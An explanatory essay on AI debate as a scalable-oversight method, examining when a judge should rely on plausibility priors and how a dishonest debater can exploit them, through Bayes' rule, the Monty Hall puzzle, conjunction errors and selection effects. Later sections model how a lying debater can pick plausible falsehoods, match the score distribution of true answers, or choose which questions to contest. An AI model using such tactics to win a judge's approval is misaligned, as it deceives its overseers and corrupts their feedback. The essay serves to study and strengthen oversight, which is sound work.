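# When a judge should trust plausibility in AI debate, and when debaters can exploit it

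## What is an AI debate, and what is the judge's prior?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. The verdict serves as a reward, so training strengthens whatever behaviour wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which aims to help people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are.

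Such methods are needed because of how developers train AI models today. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever rates well. That works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist soon has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers that look good.

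### The game and its central hope

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, the system can answer without a debate, because it has learned to choose answers it can defend against an opponent.

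Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards it because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so the judge favours Alaska again until Bob mentions that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements. The debate therefore ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

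The judge hears only one line of argument out of a vast number of possible ones, but one can be enough because the debaters choose where to look. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on, until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that in an idealised model, with perfect debaters and a fast judge who makes no errors, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes). A judge who can only check one submitted answer is limited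 to the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

With real judges, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a ..." If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, meaning any state in which neither debater could do better by changing only their own strategy. They treat the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting.

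In their own small test, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It got 59.4% of the digits right when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies would have worked. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on 74.4%. This is encouraging, but the game favours the honest player more than a verbal debate would, because the liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any.

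Barnes and colleagues had people play the debaters on tricky physics problems and found it much harder to get reliable verdicts from free-form argument. They aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

A single verdict also proves little by itself. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

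### Who chooses the answers

In the original proposal, both debaters choose what to argue, and they may argue for the same thing. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage because neither debater has to lie. In their own experiments, however, they fixed the roles in advance, as have most later experimenters.

In an assigned debate, the experimenters give each side its answer. The honest debater defends the true one and the dishonest debater defends a false one. "Dishonest" describes the debater's role, not its motive, as the model may only be following its instructions. In an open debate, at least one debater chooses what to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), only the protagonist chooses. It defends the answer that the same model would give if asked directly, and its opponent is assigned the other answer. In *Debate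 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer writes its own solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI consultant argues for one answer without an opponent. In many versions, the judge can ask the consultant questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer with 50% probability. Kenton and colleagues use the same probability to imitate a worst case of human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues instead let the consultant argue for its own answer, which they consider a cleaner baseline. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore weaker evidence for debate when the consultant was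 assigned a wrong answer half the time.

The format also affects the judge's prior. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the experimenters ran consultancy for both the correct and the incorrect answer to every question, which produces "the same 50/50 prior as debate". When the model chose which answer to defend in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, its choice was correct on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without a text, and 71% of questions involving images. So a judge who knew only that a strong model had freely picked an answer would have good reason to lean towards it.

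### The prior and Bayes' rule

The judge's prior is the probability that the judge gives an answer before hearing any argument. Experimenters usually measure it by asking the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges picked the statement they believed, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and then answered again. In theoretical work, the prior can be part of the game, as in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), where a debate starts from a probability distribution over possible worlds.

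Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after accounting for the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is.

Suppose a judge gives answer A 80% and answer B 20%. The debater for B makes an argument that is three times as probable if B is true as if A is true. The odds for A fall from 4:1 to 4:3, which is a probability of about 57%. The judge still favours A, and is right to, even though all the evidence so far points to B. A second, independent argument of the same strength brings the odds to 4:9, and A drops to about 31%. A judge who started at 50% would be at 75% for B after the first argument alone.

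An argument's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the argument is to appear if its conclusion is true than if it is false. This is easy to confuse with how convincing the argument feels. A skilled debater may be able to produce a fluent case for either side, and a case that was equally likely to appear either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the judge's prior.

### Plausibility and resolution in the Monty Hall puzzle

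Plausibility is how likely an answer seems to the judge at first sight, which may not match how often answers of that kind turn out true. A resolution is an argument or check that settles the question for the judge, which takes more than out-arguing the other side. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate experiments, wants judges to commit with high confidence only when they have a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. A judge can think one debater was clearer and answered every point, yet still lack such a reason.

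The Monty Hall puzzle shows the difference. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open a different door with a goat behind it, then offer the contestant the chance to switch to the other closed door. Does switching improve the contestant's chance of winning the car?

To a newcomer, switching seems to make no difference. Two doors remain closed and nothing seems to favour either, so each should have a 50% chance. In a study Granberg and Brown published in 1995, only 13% of 228 people switched. The reasoning is understandable, because the chances would be equal if the host had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat.

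Listing the cases shows what happens under the actual rules:

| Car is behind | Host opens | Staying with door 1 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

The three cases are equally likely, so switching wins two times in three. Bayes' rule gives the same result and shows where the newcomer goes wrong. Suppose the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the probability was 1. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either door, so the probability was one half, assuming he chooses at random. The likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of door 2, which turns prior odds of 1:1 into 2:1. The newcomer ignores how the host chose a door, and so in effect uses a likelihood ratio of 1.

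Suppose two debaters are assigned this question, and the honest one argues that switching helps while the dishonest one argues that it makes no difference. A judge who has not yet seen the list of cases has only plausibility to go on and will lean toward the wrong answer. Once the judge has seen and understood the list, they no longer need plausibility. But many judges would still reject the list after seeing it. When Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990, about 10,000 readers wrote in, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most told her she was wrong. Many people held out even against formal proofs.

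Of these judges, only the one who hasn't seen the list is relying on a prior. The refusal comes from mishandling the evidence, and a different prior wouldn't fix that. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a newcomer starts out 90% sure that switching makes no difference, which is odds of 9:1. If the newcomer would misread so short a list only once in a thousand times, the list's likelihood ratio against that belief is about 1,000. The odds become 9:1,000, and belief in "no difference" drops below 1%. The newcomer would have needed prior odds of 9,000:1 to follow the list and still be 90% sure, and hardly anyone starts out that certain about a puzzle they have just met.

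The boundary is less clear in practice. For someone who reads a proof without following it, or follows it but suspects a trick, the likelihood ratio really is small. The mathematician Paul Erdős remained unconvinced until he saw a computer simulation. In a debate this suspicion is partly justified, since one of the two debaters may well be presenting a neat argument with a hidden flaw.

"Switching helps" is an example of a counterintuitive truth, a true answer that the judge finds less plausible than a false rival. Barnes and colleagues went looking for questions with this kind of difficulty, ones that attentive judges often get wrong although their debaters understood the answers well. One of their favourites asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

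Dishonest debaters can exploit questions like these. In a debate about the Monty Hall puzzle, such a debater could falsely claim that switching makes no difference or that it hurts. Only the first claim matches what a newcomer already believes, so a debater who knows newcomers will choose that one. The newcomer's prior is exploitable because a debater who knows it can win more often with false answers by choosing answers or arguments that fit it. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for the wider problem of winning by appealing to a judge's errors instead of to the truth. Carro and colleagues list prior beliefs among the things that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit.

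In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument from one debater, Bob, could succeed if the other, Alice, opened with a falsehood that the judge already believed. A debate follows only one path through the possible arguments, and Bob's path may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

Judges will often have to decide without a resolution, because the debate ran out of room or neither side found one. They then need to decide how much weight to give plausibility. Preferring the more plausible claim may serve a judge well when nobody is choosing falsehoods to match that preference, but badly when a debater is.

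## When is it right to favour the simple, plausible answer?

The case for leaning on plausibility when nothing has settled the question is short:

1. On similar questions in the past, the more plausible answer has usually been the true one.
2. The judge can't yet tell whether this question is one of the exceptions.
3. So a judge who ignores plausibility throws away information and will be wrong more often than necessary.

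A judge who ignores plausibility still starts with a prior of even odds, which amounts to believing that plausible answers are true only half the time. As the physicist David MacKay wrote in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003), "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions". Whether leaning towards the plausible answer beats starting at 50/50 depends on the two premises.

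### Does this question resemble the past ones?

There is some reason to think plausible answers are usually true. People often judge how probable something is by how well it matches their idea of a typical case, which psychologists call representativeness. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that representative cases also tend to be common. For example, the typical summer day is warm and sunny, and so are most summer days.

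That is a general tendency, though, and a judge needs a track record on a particular kind of question. To get one, the judge could write down a first impression of each question, wait until the answers are known, and count how often those impressions were right. Choosing which past questions to count is difficult, because we mostly know the answers to questions that were easy enough to settle without a debate.

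Suppose the plausible answer is true on 800 of 1,000 questions in some field. All 200 exceptions go to debate, because experts keep disputing them, but only 200 of the other 800 do. The plausible answer is then true in half of the debates. A judge who starts from a prior of 80% is right about the field as a whole, but that prior is much too high for the questions that reach debate.

Trick questions, such as those Barnes and colleagues collected, have the opposite problem. Tversky and Kahneman designed their own problems to produce errors, and they warn that such problems give no unbiased estimate of how common the errors are. So a judge can't use a collection of puzzles or easy questions to estimate how often plausibility misleads on disputed questions.

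### Can the judge spot the exceptions?

The second premise can fail before anyone has settled the question, because asking the question may give a clue to its answer. For example, it would be odd to ask a newcomer to the Monty Hall problem whether switching doors helps if the obvious answer were right.

Suppose that 30 of 100 questions look like puzzles. The plausible answer is true on 12 of those 30 and on 68 of the other 70. A judge who always favours the plausible answer gets 80 right. A judge who favours the less plausible answer on the puzzle-like questions gets 68 + 18 = 86 right. Both judges use a prior, but the second judge's prior depends on the type of question.

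Once a resolution arrives, the premise is false. Until then, the prior should give way in proportion to the likelihood ratio of the arguments.

### A longer claim can't be more probable than its parts

Judges often prefer an answer for its simplicity as well as its plausibility. Two common reasons for preferring simplicity concern probability. A claim with more parts has more ways to be false, and a flexible explanation deserves less credit for fitting the facts. A third common reason is that short explanations feel better, which has nothing to do with how probable they are.

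Under the conjunction rule, a claim with several parts can't be more probable than any one of its parts, because whenever the whole claim is true, each part is true too. People who accept this in the abstract can still break it in practice, as Tversky and Kahneman showed with a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

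Linda's description sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. "Feminist bank teller" therefore matches it better than "bank teller" does, even though fewer women are feminist bank tellers. When the researchers dropped the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the shorter option to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still rated the longer one as more likely. Another group chose which statement to bet on for a possible $10, and 56% chose the longer one. Training helped more, with 36% making the error among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

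Knowledge of the subject gave less protection. When physicians ranked the symptoms a patient might have, an average of 91% broke the rule by ranking the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of professionals gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A different group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Neither group saw the other's question, so a misleading contrast between the two questions can't explain the gap.

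In these experiments the plausible answer is the more complicated one, so a judge who trusts plausibility won't necessarily pick the simpler answer. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an attorney who fills in guesses about an unknown motive. The guesses make the case more coherent and may persuade more people, but each one can only lower the probability that the whole case is true.

One of their tests resembles a small debate. They gave 58 students a valid argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and an invalid one, that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The invalid argument convinced 65% of the students. But when another group saw a similar problem about rolls of a die, 76% picked the valid argument, so people sometimes accept a sound argument that contradicts their impression. The wording of a question also matters. When people were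 asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when the researchers asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead.

The rule ranks two answers only when one includes all of the other's assumptions, which is usually not the case for rival answers in a debate. Suppose one answer needs a single assumption with a 50% chance of being true, while its rival needs two independent assumptions with a 90% chance each. The rival has an 81% chance of being true (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 50% for the first answer. So the judge has to consider how probable the assumptions are as well as how many there are.

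### A flexible explanation earns less credit for fitting the facts

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Bayes' rule contains a version of it, which depends on how many different results a hypothesis could have fitted. A hypothesis has to spread its probability over all the results it allows, so one that would have fitted almost anything gave each result a low probability, including the one that occurred.

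Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 4 times in 10 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which gives that result a probability of 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis is that the coin's chance of heads is one of eight values from 10% to 80%, all equally likely. The probability of 4 heads depends on the value:

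| Chance of heads | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 4 heads in 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At its best setting, 40%, the flexible hypothesis fits better than the fair coin. But it doesn't specify 40% in advance, so its likelihood is the average over all eight settings, which is 0.11. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8 in favour of the fair coin. If both hypotheses started out equally likely, the fair coin is now about 64% likely.

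The factor can be far larger. MacKay considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4 each time" fits it, and so does a cubic formula with three fractions. He treats each as one case of a broader theory, in which the added number or the fractions could have taken many other values. He gives the two theories equal prior probability and spreads each theory's probability evenly over its possible values. The theory of adding a fixed number gives the sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the cubic theory about 2.5 in a trillion, so the odds are about forty million to one for the simpler theory. MacKay acknowledges that the exact figure depends on which ranges of values he allows, but the simpler theory is favoured under any reasonable choice because the cubic theory has more to adjust.

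The simple hypothesis doesn't always win. If the coin had landed heads only once in 10 tosses, the fair coin would give that result a probability of about 0.01 and the flexible hypothesis about 0.10, so the evidence would favour the flexible hypothesis by more than 10 to 1. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, conclude that more complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress.

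MacKay separates this effect from a prior bias towards simplicity. Someone may favour simple theories from the start because they find them beautiful, or because such theories have done well in the past, and that preference belongs in the prior odds. The penalty for flexibility belongs in the likelihood ratio and applies even when the prior odds are equal. A judge who has marked an explanation down for being able to fit anything shouldn't mark it down again for being complicated, because that would count the same fault twice.

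People's intuitions seem to follow this kind of simplicity fairly well. Blanchard and colleagues told 178 participants about two equally common species of frog-like animals, velmos and zorgits, then described a mother and two babies with two red spots each. In every version, a quarter of velmos had two spots. Zorgits always had two spots in one version, between one and four in another, and between one and 100 in a third. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the family were zorgits should fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and then to 1:25. On a scale where 1 strongly favoured velmos and 6 strongly favoured zorgits, the average answer fell from 4.62 to 3.95 and then 2.55. Only 6% of participants mentioned anything to do with flexibility when explaining their choice.

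A judge who finds an answer implausible may therefore have sound reasons that they can't put into words. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) extend this idea in *From Probability to Consilience*, arguing that the qualities people value in explanations fit together as parts of Bayesian reasoning. In a debate, the judge can make the reasoning explicit by asking what other results an explanation would have fitted. If a debater blames contaminated samples for an awkward result, but would have blamed them for any other result too, the explanation deserves little credit for fitting this one.

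### Short explanations feel better

People can also prefer an explanation because it involves fewer causes, whether or not that makes it more probable. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested this with invented diseases on an alien planet, so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge. An alien has two symptoms. One disease causes both, while two other diseases cause one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% said the single disease was the most satisfying explanation.

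Choosing one disease over two is sensible if the diseases are equally common and fairly rare, because catching one is then more likely than catching two. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider one possible reason for the preference, which is that people who don't know the probabilities use simplicity as a rough guide to them.

In a second experiment, Lombrozo removed that justification by telling 144 students how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. Each student saw one of eight sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both of the more common diseases, which makes the two-disease explanation 10 times as likely. Even so, 39% of the students who saw those numbers chose the single disease.

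Across all eight sets, the students responded to the numbers by roughly the amount Bayes' rule requires, but they behaved as if they had started with odds of about 4 to 1 (a prior of 79%) for the simpler explanation. Nothing in the problem justified those odds, because the numbers already accounted for how common the diseases were.

Most of this extra preference seems to come from uncertainty about the probabilities. In another experiment, the two-disease explanation was 1.5 times as likely as the simple one. When Lombrozo also told participants how many aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the simple explanation, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment with the same disease rates. Changing the wording of the question had less effect. When Lombrozo asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving that number, 46% chose the simple explanation,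 which wasn't significantly different from 61%.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes fit together. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes a study of 544 adults who read one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for the simple one was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects. It was weaker when there was only one effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. Because the preference changes with the causal structure, it is hard to defend as a general guide to which answers are true.

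### What a sound prior is worth in a debate

Suppose a judge faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the plausible answer is true on 80 of them. The arguments on each question, taken together, have a 75% chance of pointing to the true answer, whether or not that answer is plausible, so their likelihood ratio is 75 to 25, or 3.

One judge starts from the prior odds, which are 4:1 for the plausible answer. If the arguments also favour that answer, the odds rise to 12:1, or about 92%. If they favour the other answer, the judge is still about 57% confident in the plausible one and picks it. The other judge starts at even odds and so always follows the arguments.

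| | Judge who uses the prior | Judge who starts at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 questions with a plausible true answer | 80 right | 60 right |
| 20 questions with a counterintuitive truth | 0 right | 15 right |
| All 100 questions | 80 right | 75 right |

The judge who uses the prior is right more often overall, and the reasoning is sound. Arguments favour the less plausible answer on 35 questions, and that answer is wrong on 20 of them and right on 15. The plausible answer is therefore true 57% of the time in these cases, as the judge believed. But this judge is wrong whenever the true answer is counterintuitive, and would have reached the same 100 verdicts without hearing any arguments.

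The debate did change how sure the judge was. A verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge's belief was 92% or 57%. If the judge reports those numbers, we can identify the 35 doubtful questions, which include 15 of the 20 counterintuitive truths. More argument would help most on those doubtful questions.

The conflict disappears when the arguments are better. If they point to the truth 90% of the time, their likelihood ratio is 9, which outweighs the prior odds of 4. When the arguments favour the less plausible answer, the odds of the plausible one fall to 4:9, so both judges follow the arguments. Each gets 90 questions right, including 18 of the 20 counterintuitive ones. The turning point in this example is 80%, where the arguments are exactly as strong as the prior.

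Real arguments vary in strength, and a prior is more useful to a judge who can tell strong ones from weak ones. Suppose the arguments are right 60% of the time on half of the questions of each kind, and 90% of the time on the other half. A judge who always follows the arguments still gets 75 answers right. A judge who also uses the prior chooses the plausible answer in the weak debates and follows the arguments in the strong ones, which gives 85 right answers (40 + 45), including 9 of the 20 counterintuitive truths.

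All of this assumes that the plausible answer is true 80% of the time. When the arguments are right 75% of the time, a judge with the 4:1 prior always picks the plausible answer, so that judge's score is the share of questions on which the plausible answer is true. If that share is 50%, as it was after experts had filtered the questions, the judge gets 50 out of 100 questions right, while a judge who starts at even odds still gets 75. Using the prior therefore gains five questions per 100 when the 80% figure is correct and loses 25 when the true share is 50%. With arguments this accurate, favouring the plausible answer helps only if that answer is true more than 75% of the time.

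### The conditions for relying on the prior

The prior has to be calibrated on the kind of question being debated. A good record in the same subject isn't enough if the disputed questions differ from the rest. A judge with no record on such questions should stay closer to even odds and treat an unusual question as a warning that the usual record may not apply.

The prior also has to be open to revision, which depends partly on its size. A judge who is 80% sure needs a likelihood ratio above 4 to change sides, one who is 99% sure needs more than 99, and one who is completely sure can never change. But even a moderate prior can resist revision if it affects how the judge takes in the evidence. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, students saw pictures of individual aliens with and without each disease, and later estimated how common each disease was. In one version, about 7% of the aliens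 had the single disease, and the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the simple one. Students who chose the two-disease explanation estimated on average that 8% had the single disease, while those who chose the simple explanation estimated 19%. Lombrozo argues that the choice probably distorted the estimate, because students who chose the simple explanation made no such error when it was likely to be true. A judge who misremembers evidence in this way counts the prior twice, because the remembered evidence already reflects it.

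Finally, nobody should have chosen the answers to fit the prior. The 80% figure applies to questions whose false answers arose in the ordinary way, such as through honest mistakes. The writer of a multiple-choice test breaks this condition by looking for tempting wrong options, and a dishonest debater who picks its own falsehood has an even stronger reason to look for a tempting one.

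## What is plausibility worth when a debater chose the false answer?

A dishonest debater who can choose from many falsehoods will usually find one that sounds more plausible than an honest mistake. A judge who assumes that a false answer would be an honest mistake will therefore overestimate how likely the debater's answer is to be true.

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes companies bidding for the oil under a tract of land, each relying on its own estimate of the oil's value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner is likely to have estimated too high, so learning that an estimate won is a reason to lower it. The falsehood a judge hears in a debate may likewise have been chosen over others because it sounded more plausible.

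### The most plausible of n falsehoods

The size of the effect depends on how many falsehoods the debater could choose from. Suppose the judge gives every answer a plausibility score s between 0 and 1. Let f(s) be the density of scores among ordinary false answers, meaning how common scores near s are, and let F(s) be the share of those answers that score s or less. The dishonest debater considers n ordinary falsehoods with independent scores and defends the one that scores highest.

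For the chosen falsehood to score s, one candidate has to score s and the other n − 1 have to score less, which each of them does with probability F(s). Any of the n candidates could be the one on top, so the density of the chosen falsehood's score is

n · f(s) · F(s)^(n−1)

Now suppose the judge sees two answers, knows that exactly one is true, and has nothing else to go on. One scores s1 and the other scores s2, which is lower. Either the true answer scored s1 and the false one s2, or the reverse. If g(s) is the density of scores among true answers, and the falsehood is an ordinary one, the odds that the more plausible answer is true are g(s1) × f(s2) to g(s2) × f(s1). If the debater chose the falsehood from n candidates, the new density takes the place of f on both sides. The n cancels, and the result is the old odds multiplied by

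(F(s2) / F(s1))^(n−1)

Fewer falsehoods score below s2 than below s1, so the fraction is less than 1, and every extra candidate lowers the odds further.

Suppose true answers have density 2s and ordinary false ones 2(1 − s), so true answers tend to score higher. The two answers in the debate score 0.8 and 0.4. If the false answer is an ordinary one, the odds that the 0.8 answer is true are 1.6 × 1.2 to 0.8 × 0.4, or 6 to 1. The share of ordinary false answers scoring below s, F(s), is 0.64 at 0.4 and 0.96 at 0.8, so each extra false candidate the debater can choose from multiplies those odds by two thirds.

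| Falsehoods to choose from | Odds for the 0.8 answer against the 0.4 answer | Chance that the 0.8 answer is true | Accuracy of always picking the more plausible answer, over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | 57% |
| 10 | 1 to 6.4 | 14% | 45% |

With five candidates, the odds are about even. With ten, they favour the 0.4 answer by about 6 to 1, and a judge who always picks the more plausible answer does worse than a coin flip.

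A judge who still believes the odds are 6 to 1 at that point may have done the arithmetic correctly. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a reader who weighs everything that advocates show but doesn't consider how they selected it. This reader acts exactly like a Bayesian who believes the selection had nothing to do with the truth or the evidence. The judge likewise makes a false assumption about where the falsehood came from, and reading the two answers more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

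The correction isn't always this large. If the answers score 0.99 and 0.9, the odds for the more plausible one are 11 to 1 without the correction and still about 10 to 1 with ten candidates. Ordinary falsehoods rarely score 0.99, so even the most plausible of ten does so only about once in a thousand tries.

The judge usually won't know n either. If the debater is initially equally likely to have used the first falsehood it found or the best of ten, the odds for the 0.8 answer are about 0.9 to 1, so the judge should be close to undecided. The judge shouldn't give the two cases equal weight in the final odds, because a falsehood that scores 0.8 is evidence that the debater searched.

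It also doesn't matter who searched for the false answer. In an assigned debate, the experimenters may have done so, as in an experiment with detective stories where the wrong answer was the innocent character readers most suspected.

The judge can infer more when it sees the false answers the debater didn't choose. Suppose a question has four options, the debate is between the ones that score 0.8 and 0.4, and the judge can see that the other two score below 0.4. If the debater always defends the most plausible falsehood, these two answers would be debated whichever of them is true, and the odds go back to 6 to 1. If one of the unused options scores 0.6 instead, the judge can be sure that the 0.8 answer is false, because a debater arguing against a true 0.8 answer would have chosen the 0.6 option. Both inferences depend on the debater always choosing this way, which it can stop doing.

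### Why the judge shouldn't switch to the implausible answer

With ten candidates, the 0.4 answer is more likely to be true. Preferring implausible answers for this reason would help the judge only while the dishonest debater keeps choosing the most plausible falsehood. With further training, the debater would learn to defend the least plausible falsehood instead.

In the illustration, a judge who always picks the less plausible answer is right 55% of the time against a debater who defends the best-sounding of ten falsehoods. If the debater switches to the worst-sounding of ten, the same judge is right 0.4% of the time. The correction for the number of candidates also reverses, with each extra candidate now multiplying the odds for the 0.8 answer by 9 instead of by two thirds.

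A more careful judge could work out the odds separately for each pair of scores. If the debater always defends the best of ten false answers, and the judge knows this, the judge is right about 69% of the time. Some true answers score higher than the debater can usually reach, and some score lower than any answer it would choose. So plausibility can still be informative after selection, as long as the judge knows how the debater selects.

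Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, consider an evaluator who sees one test result and has to accept or reject something, such as a new treatment. A biased researcher may have run the test k times and reported only the best result. An evaluator who knows this requires a better result before accepting. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the evaluator does better with the selected result than with a random one, because the best of k results varies less. With exponential noise, which produces extreme values more often, the evaluator does worse with the selected result.

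Their evaluator knows which way to correct because the researcher always wants the result to look as high as possible. A debate judge lacks this advantage because a dishonest debater will defend whichever kind of falsehood the judge favours, plausible or implausible.

People may not correct properly even when the direction of the correction is clear. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment on an earlier version of the same economists' model. Participants who played the researcher behaved as the theory predicted and always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, but those who played the evaluator departed significantly from the theory.

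### When the liar can match true answers

A debater with enough falsehoods available can do better than picking the most or least plausible one. It can choose falsehoods so that their scores have the same distribution as those of true answers. In the illustration, true answers score around 0.8 twice as often as they score around 0.4, so the debater would defend falsehoods with those scores in the same proportion.

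The scores of false answers then have density g, the same as those of true answers. The odds for the more plausible answer become g(s1) × g(s2) to g(s2) × g(s1), which is 1 to 1 for every pair of scores. No rule based on plausibility alone can beat 50% against this debater. A judge who gives plausibility no weight also gets 50% from the scores alone, whatever the debater does. Neither side can improve on that, so the judge should start from even odds and decide based on the arguments.

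*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes a sender with a similar freedom, who can leave observations out of a dataset before showing it to a reader. By dropping the right ones, the sender can make the remaining data look like a sample from any distribution. The reader doesn't know how much data the sender started with, so can't tell how much is missing.

To match the plausibility scores of true answers, a debater needs many falsehoods to choose from and good knowledge of how the judge will score them. In the illustration, 2% of true answers score above 0.99. A debater with ten falsehoods has one that scores that high in only 0.1% of debates, which is too rare to match the true answers. With a thousand falsehoods, it has one in nearly 10% of debates, which is more than enough.

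This suggests that a judge's prior stays more useful on questions with few possible answers, such as which of three suspects committed a crime. If the answer could be any number or any explanation, a strong debater has far more falsehoods to choose from. A judge who knows only that the dishonest debater had many false answers to choose from should stay close to even odds.

### Choosing the question, or when to lie

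A yes/no question has only one false answer, so the debater cannot search for a more plausible one. If someone picks the questions at random and assigns the sides, a prior that is accurate for those questions is as informative as it would be without the debater. But a non-random choice of questions can mislead the judge, and so can a system that decides for itself when to lie.

In the earlier example, the plausible answer was true on 800 of 1,000 questions, and experts' disputes decided which questions reached the judge. Suppose instead that all the questions are yes/no and that someone who wants judges to believe falsehoods chooses which ones to debate. This person picks 50 of the 800 questions whose plausible answer is true and 150 of the 200 whose plausible answer is false. A question is then 12 times as likely to reach the judge if its plausible answer is false (75% against 6.25%). The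 prior odds that the plausible answer is true were 4 to 1, and the judge should divide them by 12. The result is odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance that the plausible answer is true.

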